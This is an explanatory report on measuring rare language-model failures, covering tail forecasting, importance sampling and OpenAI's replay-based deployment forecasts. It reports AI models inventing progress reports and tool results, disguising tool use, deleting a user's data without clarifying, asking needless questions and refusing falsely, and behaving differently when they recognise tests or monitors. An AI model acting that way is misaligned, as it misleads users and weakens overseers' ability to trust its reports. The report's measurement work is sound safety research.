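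False refusals of people in unusual circumstances may be the most neglected failures. Stress tests mostly look for replies that are too permissive, and a compact benign set includes few people in such circumstances. OpenAI tested its safety summaries on everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. That is reassuring for ordinary requests such as recipes and emails, but a harder case would be someone who talked about suicide last month and now needs to know how much paracetamol to give a feverish child.

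## Estimating failure rates too rare to observe directly

If 3,000 random prompts produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. Developers of services with millions of users often need to know about much rarer failures. Some researchers have tried to estimate the rates of these failures by measuring how close each test prompt comes to producing a failure and extrapolating to a larger number of prompts. Others have changed how prompts or responses are chosen so that failures are more common in the test than in real use, then corrected the estimate for that change.

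### Elicitation probability

A single response reveals little about a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that any one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Prompts with elicitation probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001 would both nearly always pass a one-response test, though the first is a thousand times as likely to produce the behaviour. The overall failure rate is the average elicitation probability over all messages in the traffic.

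Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast how risky the riskiest of, say, 100,000 prompts will be from a test on 1,000. Their method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of test prompts that score at least as high, which is 1 in 1,000 for the top prompt and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth.
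4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share, plotted against the score.
5. Extend the line to a rarer share, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

The score rises with *p* but has no upper or lower limit, so extending the line can never give a probability above 1. The reason to expect a straight line is extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For many kinds of data, the distribution of these largest values approaches one of three standard forms. If that form is the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share above a score falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues give only an informal argument that elicitation probabilities should behave this way, so the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

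If *a* is the slope of the line, which is negative, and *b* its intercept, the score *Q* that 1 prompt in *n* reaches satisfies:

log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

Since log(1/*n*) is −log *n*, this gives:

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

This last formula appears in the paper with the opposite sign on *b*, which must be an error because that version does not follow from the line before. The forecast probability is exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

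Suppose that 1 test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 0.01. The line through these two points has *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −15.58, and gives these forecasts:

| Riskiest prompts | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.93 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.53 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.12 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.72 | 0.13 |
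| 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.31 | 0.26 |

With the sign as printed, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would be 0.99 instead of 0.13.

The forecast is sensitive to the riskiest test prompts. If the second measurement were 0.005 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would fall to 0.04, and if it were 0.02, the forecast would rise to 0.29. Fitting the line to ten prompts reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

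An elicitation probability of 0.13 for the riskiest prompt is also very different from an overall failure rate of 13%. If the line held across the riskiest 1% of prompts, those prompts would add only about 0.005 percentage points to the overall failure rate, or 50 failures per million messages.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues mostly tested the method on misuse. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained not to refuse write 100,000 queries meant to extract harmful information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then gave these queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most tests, they calculated the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. This takes a single run of the model and can measure tiny probabilities, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

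They then used tests on 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For comparison, they tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table averages the errors over the nine larger set sizes. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten, and an error of 2 means it was wrong by a factor of a hundred.

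| Queries tested | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Even with 1,000 queries, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten. If that 72% figure covers the same forecasts as the table, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimating less often is an advantage in safety testing, where a forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release a faulty model.

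The researchers also forecast the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a threshold such as 0.5, with a typical error of about sixfold. Their forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful response among up to 500,000 had an average error of about twentyfold. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. For instance, 100,000 prompts that each have an elicitation probability of 0.00001 together have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

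Forecasts were much better in a smaller test that counted actual responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 10,000 queries 100 or 500 times each, and the researchers checked whether each response contained a substance-specific keyword. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that the riskiest query in the larger set would be no worse than the riskiest one tested gave an error of about a factor of 3. But with at most 500 responses per query, the researchers could not measure elicitation probabilities much below 1 in 500, so the test provides little evidence about very rare behaviour.

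In the experiment closest to ordinary use, the researchers did not try to make the model misbehave. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and the researchers combined these with multiple-choice questions, including one about whether the model would resist or accept a temporary shutdown. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of the undesirable answer was about 15%, but it rose to about 55% in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test set had made that answer the more likely one. Jones and colleagues point out that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in a conversation.

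### Forecasting from a benign set

The forecast is valid only if the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. A random sample of recent logs may come close, at least until users or their habits change. An evenly spread sample does not, because prompts that make up 1 in 1,000 of the sample make up a different share of the traffic. Weighting could correct the shares, but it could not restore prompts that a tester screened out as doubtful. Those may well include the riskiest prompts, and the fitted line depends on only ten of the riskiest.

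Estimating elicitation probabilities by counting responses can also make some prompts look riskier than they are. Suppose that all 1,000 prompts in a test have the same elicitation probability of 0.01, and the model answers each one 100 times. Chance alone would make the riskiest-looking prompt fail five or six times, and the tester would see a tail of high-risk prompts that doesn't exist. New responses to the top prompts would show that their true risk is lower.

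The method does not suit a guard classifier that always gives the same prompt the same verdict, because each prompt's elicitation probability is then either 0 or 1, leaving no intermediate values to extrapolate from. But such a classifier usually takes little compute, so a tester can often run it on the whole sampling frame instead of forecasting.

Jones and colleagues never forecast more than 1,000-fold beyond the size of the test set, because checking a longer forecast would take too many prompts. Going from 1,000 test prompts to the 100 million messages a large service might handle in a day would be a 100,000-fold extrapolation. They think the method would extend to such scales, but they have not tested it there.

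### Importance sampling

If a model fails on a particular prompt 1 time in 10,000, a tester who collects 500 responses has a 95% chance of seeing no failures. With importance sampling, the tester instead collects responses from an altered version of the model that fails more often. The tester weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of responses.

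Suppose there is only one bad response, which the original model gives with probability 0.0001 and the altered model with probability 0.2. Its weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. About 100 of 500 responses from the altered model will be bad, so the estimated rate for the original model is about 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which is correct.

Importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates if the altered model produces some failures often and others very rarely. For example, the original model might have two bad responses, A and B, each with a probability of 0.00005. If the altered model gives A 20% of the time but B only 1 time in 100,000, A has a weight of 0.00025 and B a weight of 5. The estimates are still right on average, but in 99.5% of tests with 500 responses, B never appears and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true rate. In the other 0.5%, B appears and the estimate jumps to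 about 0.01, a hundred times too high.

Long responses make this worse because a response's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original model were 5% more likely than the altered one to choose each of 200 tokens, the response would have a weight of about 17,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) therefore monitors the weights while training the altered model and holds it closer to the original when a few responses start to dominate.

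### Splitting

Splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can be the last of four stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance once the previous stage has happened. The tester needs a score for how close each sample is to the event and a way to make new samples from the closest ones.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting to estimate how often artificial prompts make a model produce at least 20,000 tokens. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to high reasoning effort, 1,000 prompts and kept the tenth that produced the longest responses, which all had at least 878 tokens. They then made small random changes to these prompts, keeping only versions whose responses still reached 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts again. They repeated these steps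 as the cutoff for the longest tenth rose to 1,719 tokens and then 8,118. In the last set, about a third of responses reached 20,000 tokens.

Multiplying the shares gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The whole procedure took 3,700 responses. The same number of responses to random prompts would have included only one or two that long, too few for a good estimate.

Splitting works best when a failure can be measured by degree, as length can. A false refusal is usually yes-or-no, so the tester would need a graded substitute, such as a guard classifier's score. The new samples that splitting produces also resemble the ones they came from, so a thousand of them are less informative than a thousand independent samples.

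### Estimates for one fixed prompt

Several 2026 studies hold the prompt constant and estimate how often the model's random choices lead to a bad response. In other words, they estimate an elicitation probability. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, began by measuring how much a single response can miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, and sampled 10,000 responses to each:

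| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one response each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The researchers used importance sampling to reach similar estimates with a tenth to a twentieth as many responses. They made each model less safe by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which they found by comparing its activity on safe and unsafe examples. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

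The researchers also tested harmless prompts on two of the models, estimating how often 20 prompts led to flattery or undue agreement and how often another 20 led to invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour. The researchers chose leading prompts because a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of producing either fault. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method works on benign prompts, but not that either fault is common in ordinary traffic.

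An accurate estimate for one prompt does not reliably predict the elicitation probability of a similar prompt. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The elicitation probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in a million for the original request and 0.19 for the riskiest rewording. If benign prompts behave similarly, a tester who estimates the elicitation probability of one prompt per cluster will learn little about the rest of the cluster.

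Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest elicitation probabilities among the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. The test was easy because the split was random and nearly every request had rewordings in both parts. New users would also bring requests that the tester had never seen in any wording.

Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events. They trained the model's weights to make the event more likely, which requires no initial examples of it. They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, and on a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. Some events had probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. They chose events whose true probabilities they could calculate independently, such as particular tokens appearing in the output.

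For token events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after counting the computation used for training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 responses per estimate, 95% of estimates were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to tell a one-in-a-million fault from a one-in-a-billion one, but not to measure a modest improvement between two versions of a chatbot.

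*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to partly written responses. The program pauses at intervals, copies unfinished responses that seem to be heading for a failure, and drops some of the others. Copies share the weight of the response they came from, so the total weight does not change. The original model writes all the text, and the estimate is right on average even if the program is bad at identifying which responses are likely to fail.

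But poor guesses make the estimate less precise. In a test with TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, one opening led to a toxic story about 1 time in 80,000. The best versions of the method were about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. A version that judged unfinished stories only by how toxic they already were did worse than ordinary sampling, probably because the first few words of a story rarely show whether it will become toxic. The 1 in 80,000 rate was itself uncertain, since it was based on only around 13 toxic stories in about a million ordinary samples.

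Splitting has an advantage when a safety policy changes. Liu and colleagues estimated the rate of highly toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same stories. Two methods that steer the model towards failures gave estimates about 60% too low at the lowest threshold, because they had concentrated on the original kind of failure. Splitting stayed within 15% of the reference rate. The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests. The failure rates they published in detail, for Llama, were between 0.25% and 4%, high enough for ordinary sampling to measure easily.

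*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) separates estimating how often rare responses occur from exploring what they look like. A developer can repair a fault after seeing one example, even if the estimate of its rate is poor. The paper's method produces rare responses by repeatedly changing parts of existing ones. This method found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000 when Yang and colleagues compared it with their own.

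None of these methods corrects the errors of an automatic judge, so more efficient sampling can make a wrong figure more precise. Most also require access to the model's internal workings, or at least to the probability of every token. An outside tester who can only send prompts to a commercial chatbot usually has neither.

### Estimates over a population of prompts

To find a service's failure rate, a developer needs an estimate over many prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied a simplified form of this problem. Its prompts were strings of randomly chosen tokens, and the rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next. Earlier tests on about 4 billion random prompts had established the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

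Methods that searched for suitable prompts often found none and estimated the probability as zero. Another method, which recombined pieces of the model's internal activity, tended to overestimate the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which applies splitting to internal activity, was closer to the truth on average, but its estimates varied more. They argue that the best choice depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, so a developer worried about a catastrophe may prefer an estimate that is too high. Their models had only one to four layers, and some of the internal states the method finds may not correspond to any real prompt.

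Eshra and colleagues' method needs no access to the model beyond its responses, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open models. To define a population of prompts, they used a second language model's embeddings to turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens. The choice of this second model strongly affected the results. These are the estimated chances of a response of at least 20,000 tokens:

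| Model tested | Prompts made with Qwen3-0.6B | Prompts made with the tested model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 30.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.9% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Nemotron's rate is about 60 times as high in the second column as in the first, although the model and the definition of failure are the same. Eshra and colleagues say their figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in real use. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the artificial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so these prompts are evidently far from ordinary messages. The first column is still useful for comparing models, because all of them received prompts from the same population.

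*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to the choice of inputs. A program uses a small number of trials to learn which inputs a model tends to get wrong. It then draws more of those inputs and reweights the results to match the original mix of inputs. The method is meant to distinguish models that seem equally good on ordinary tests. Over a million queries, a model with 99.9% accuracy makes about 1,000 mistakes, while one with 99.999% accuracy makes about 10.

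### Enriched sampling from real traffic

Developers can apply the same idea to their own logs through enriched sampling. The tester samples suspicious-looking conversations at a higher rate than the rest, reviews the samples from both groups, and weights each group's failure rate by its share of the traffic. To choose conversations, the tester can use any signal that is related to failures and measurable across the logs.

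OpenAI has used worsening user sentiment as such a signal. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), language models searched past ChatGPT conversations for users whose sentiment got worse, then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

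Several of the faults came from ordinary requests. In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. In another, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but did not make clear whether to remove cells or entire rows. ChatGPT did not ask, and its macro deleted all of the user's data. A tester who read only the macro might have missed the fault, which became obvious when the user complained.

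The search is a good way to find faults, but the published ratio does not give their rate. Violation rates of 2% and 1% would fit a ratio of two, and so would 0.02% and 0.01%. Knowing the rate among the suspicious conversations would not be enough either. In this invented example, two services have the same rate in that group:

| Conversations | Share of traffic | Violation rate, service A | Violation rate, service B |
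|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment gets worse | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| All others | 95% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All conversations | 100% | 1.05% | 0.11% |

A tester who reviewed only the conversations with worsening sentiment could not tell these services apart, although service A has almost ten times as many violations. The tester would also miss about 90% of service A's violations, because they occur in the much larger group of conversations without worsening sentiment. The tester therefore has to sample that group too.

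Suppose the tester reviews 1,000 conversations from each group at service A and finds 20 violations in the first and 10 in the second. The weighted rate is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.05%, which matches the true rate. A simple random sample of 2,000 would have contained about 21 violations instead of 30, but it would have estimated the rate more precisely, with a standard error of 0.23 percentage points instead of 0.30. A signal that only doubles the chance of a violation is useful for finding examples but of little help in measuring how common they are.

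A stronger signal of which conversations contain violations can help testers find more of them and estimate their overall rate more precisely. For example, a classifier might flag 1% of conversations, with violations in 5% of these but only 0.005% of the rest. A random sample of 2,000 conversations would then contain about one violation on average. A sample of 500 flagged and 1,500 unflagged conversations would contain about 25, and the standard error of the estimated overall rate would fall from 0.052 to 0.021 percentage points.

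Yet the 1,500 unflagged conversations reviewed would probably contain no violations, and finding none in a sample of that size cannot rule out a violation rate of 0.2% among all unflagged conversations. That rate would add about four times as much to the overall rate as the flagged conversations do. A single violation in the unflagged sample would more than double the estimate, because each conversation in it represents so much of the traffic. Importance sampling has the same problem when a rare response has a huge weight. The only real remedy is to review more unflagged conversations.

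How many failures a search misses in the rest of the traffic depends on the signal it uses. Worsening sentiment cannot reveal a fault that users don't notice or that pleases them, such as flattery. It may also miss many false refusals, because someone whose first message is refused may leave, and a conversation with one user message has no change in sentiment to detect. A guard classifier's score would be a better signal for false refusals by the filter itself, but a poor one for invented progress reports, which contain nothing that looks harmful.

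## How well replayed conversations predict behaviour after release

Developers can check an estimated failure rate by measuring the same failure again after release. Williams and colleagues did this for three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Their method, Deployment Simulation, replays recent ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model and uses the share of bad replies as a forecast. Their sample is far larger than a compact set, but the results still matter for any benign set drawn from logs, because every such set uses old messages to predict how a new model will behave with users.

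### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Draw conversation prefixes at random from recent traffic with the current model.
2. Have the new model write one reply to each.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have a grader model count each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
5. After release, have the same grader count misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model, and compare the two rates.

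The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. No category covers false refusal, and the closest is "confirmation hacking", in which the model asks needless questions instead of doing the task. OpenAI notes that the method could forecast any property of a model's replies, so a developer could add false refusals, as long as the replay included the product's filters as well as the model.

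The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved their software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

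### Two ways to score a forecast

The main measure is the symmetric multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2, and a perfect forecast has an error of 1. The ratio is undefined when one rate is zero, so the researchers add half a case to every count and one to the number of replies. A fault that never appears in 200,000 replies then has a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

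For their significance tests, they used the binomial negative log-likelihood. If a forecast gives a fault the probability *p*, and the fault appears in *K* of *N* real replies, the score is:

−(*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)) / *N*

A lower score means that the forecast gave the real count a higher probability. This measure gives common faults more weight. Forecasting half the true rate raises the score about a hundred times as much for a fault that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies as for one that occurs three times.

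### Whether faults become more or less common

Release decisions often require knowing only whether a fault will become more or less common. The researchers compared their forecasts of the direction of change with those from Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and that OpenAI uses in its system cards. The set covers nine of the harmful-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases.

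The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the 27 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Across all 27 cases, replay was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. When the researchers added the categories that Challenging Prompts does not cover, replay correctly predicted the direction of about 84% of the large changes.

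Three of the difficult prompts' six errors on large changes came from one category, extremism. Every model answered all of those prompts safely, so the set predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as an error. Without extremism, the scores would be 9 of 10 for replay and 7 of 10 for the difficult prompts, a much smaller gap. But the extremism errors still reflect a real weakness of difficult prompts, because a set that every model passes cannot show a change in either direction.

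Only four of the 13 large changes come from GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts. Replay predicted all four correctly, while the difficult prompts predicted two.

### Forecasting the rates themselves

These are some of the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The last column shows the error from assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would stay the same.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Error of forecast | Error if no change assumed |
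|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and it did. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the browser tool to do sums and disguises this. Replay predicted that the rate would fall sharply, but it more than tripled. On a service with 100 million messages a day, the forecast would have been 1,700 cases daily and the real number about 35,200. The 12-out-of-13 figure excludes this error because Challenging Prompts has no category for calculator hacking.

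The researchers had registered the hypothesis that replay would predict behaviour better than assuming no change, but the test did not support it. Replay had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). The result depended heavily on a few common faults. Excluding fabricated facts would have given replay the better average, while excluding lying about tools would have put it much further behind. The test is therefore weak evidence about how replay would do on another release.

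Other summaries of the results are also less impressive beside this baseline. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs from three releases, but almost any sensible guess would correlate well because some faults are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, and the median error is about 1.5 with either method.

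Replay is most useful when a rate changes. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute the difference partly to a fixed bias in their software, which matters most where little else has changed. Developers learn which rates actually changed only after release, so they can't use this pattern to choose between replay and old rates for each category beforehand.

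The researchers also used Challenging Prompts to forecast rates. For each category, they fitted a line relating three earlier models' results on these prompts to the models' real rates. Replay scored better in 6 of 9 categories. For non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to Challenging Prompts, and the fitted line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. Replay forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

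This comparison gave *p* = 0.047, but the researchers say it should not count as confirmation. After seeing the outcomes, they found an error in their calculations for the difficult prompts, and correcting it improved that method's results. Before the correction, replay had done better in 8 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.006). A second error also favoured replay. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse. Replay's test against that assumption was not significant even before the corrections (*p* = 0.20).

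News coverage did not always include the test that replay failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports replay's 92% success rate and the 54% for standard tests, but omits the comparison with a prediction that rates would stay unchanged, where replay did much less well.

### Old prompts and unrealistic tests

A forecast can be wrong because users send different messages after the release, or because the test does not reproduce the conditions in which the model will run. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply both to prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations and to prefixes from its own, then made three comparisons:

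| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4's replies to its own prefixes, in the test and in real use | Error from the test environment |
| GPT-5.4's test replies to GPT-5.2's prefixes and to its own | Error from old prompts |
| GPT-5.4's test replies to GPT-5.2's prefixes, and its replies in real use | Total error |

The errors from the test environment and from using older prompts can partly cancel. Suppose a fault's real rate is 20 per 100,000, but the model shows it only 10 times per 100,000 when it replays its own conversations. The test environment has made the measured rate too low by a factor of 2. If the older prompts provoke the fault more often and raise the test rate to 15 per 100,000, they add an error in the opposite direction by a factor of 1.5. The final rate is then too low by a factor of 1.33, which is a smaller error than either one alone.

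The biggest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21, so the environment must have reduced calculator hacking at least eightfold. The researchers suspect this happened mainly because they generated replies with different software from the live service, a problem they have since corrected.

A tester with a benign set should therefore check the test setup before replacing old prompts. A missing system prompt or a tool that behaves differently could change the false-refusal rate more than a few months of change in users' messages. But the study provides no evidence that very old prompts are safe to use, because GPT-5.2's conversations were only about 6 to 15 weeks older than the GPT-5.4 conversations the researchers used to check the forecasts.

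### How rates change within one deployment

A model's misbehaviour rates also change while it is in use. For GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers compared each category's rate from week to week and between successive models. The median variation within a deployment was greater than the median change between models, but for the categories with the largest changes, the change between models was greater.

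Changes in users' messages are only one possible reason for the weekly variation, because OpenAI also changed system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments. Chance probably contributed too. If GPT-5.2's 200,000 conversations were spread evenly over its seven weeks, a fault with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about three times a week, and a week with six cases would not be surprising.

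The researchers drew prompts from the whole previous deployment, hoping to cover more kinds of use and seasonal changes. They now think the most recent weeks might have given better forecasts. The weekly variation gives testers a reason to record the dates of a prompt sample and to avoid attributing every change in the false-refusal rate to a new model.

### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

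A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. To find out how recognisable replays are, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reply to its own old prefixes, then compared the results with its real conversations and with traditional evaluations. They used three measures:

- **Detection.** A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the whole exchange and judged whether it came from real use or a test.
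- **Stated awareness.** A monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment.
- **Metagaming.** Another monitor looked for any reasoning about how people might grade or oversee the model.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Stated awareness | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
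| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The detector seems to have relied mostly on format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The 26.8% in the table comes almost entirely from one group of about 6,000 exchanges in which the model could sabotage a safety evaluation. In 8 of the 15 datasets in that collection, the monitor found no stated awareness.

These figures are good evidence that replayed chats look real to the model, but weaker evidence about whether benign sets do. The traditional evaluations tested scheming, cheating, mathematics and programming, and none consisted of everyday requests. A model might easily recognise XSTest's odd questions as a test, but hardly ever recognise a set of plain requests for recipes as one. A tester could use the same detector to compare a benign set with ordinary traffic.

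All three rates were slightly lower in replays than in real conversations. A reply in an online discussion of the paper suggests that failing tools sometimes make a model suspect it is being tested, and that this happened more often in real use than in replays without simulated tools.

Other developers have begun to make similar comparisons. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety evaluations as in deployment traffic. The exception was a test of attempts to trick Beam, in which it sometimes pointed out the trick. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a related method, LURE, which replays real sessions with AI agents and adds a test prompt at the end. LURE can test a rare danger in a realistic setting, but because the prompt is added, the results don't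 estimate how often the danger occurs.

### Replaying work with tools

An AI agent's work is harder to replay, because the files and websites it used may have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees used the coding agent Codex.

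The simulation became more realistic when the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra information and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

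Later tests were somewhat less successful. Simulations fooled the judge 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026) and 42.6% of the time for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Both tests used a newer judge than the original study, so the lower rates may be due to a better judge rather than worse simulations.

In the Astra test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Test awareness is therefore less likely to explain Astra's better result, although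 a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Replays closely matched real use in GPT-5.2's chats, but that evidently does not carry over automatically to newer models and longer tasks.

### Replaying WildChat instead of private logs

Outside testers cannot draw prefixes from OpenAI's logs. To test how well outsiders could forecast behaviour without those logs, the researchers repeated the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with 100,000 random conversations from WildChat.

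Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44 using WildChat, compared with 1.75 using recent logs. Predictions based on WildChat were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside tester could therefore use WildChat to tell a rare fault from a common one, but it may be unreliable for ranking two similar models.

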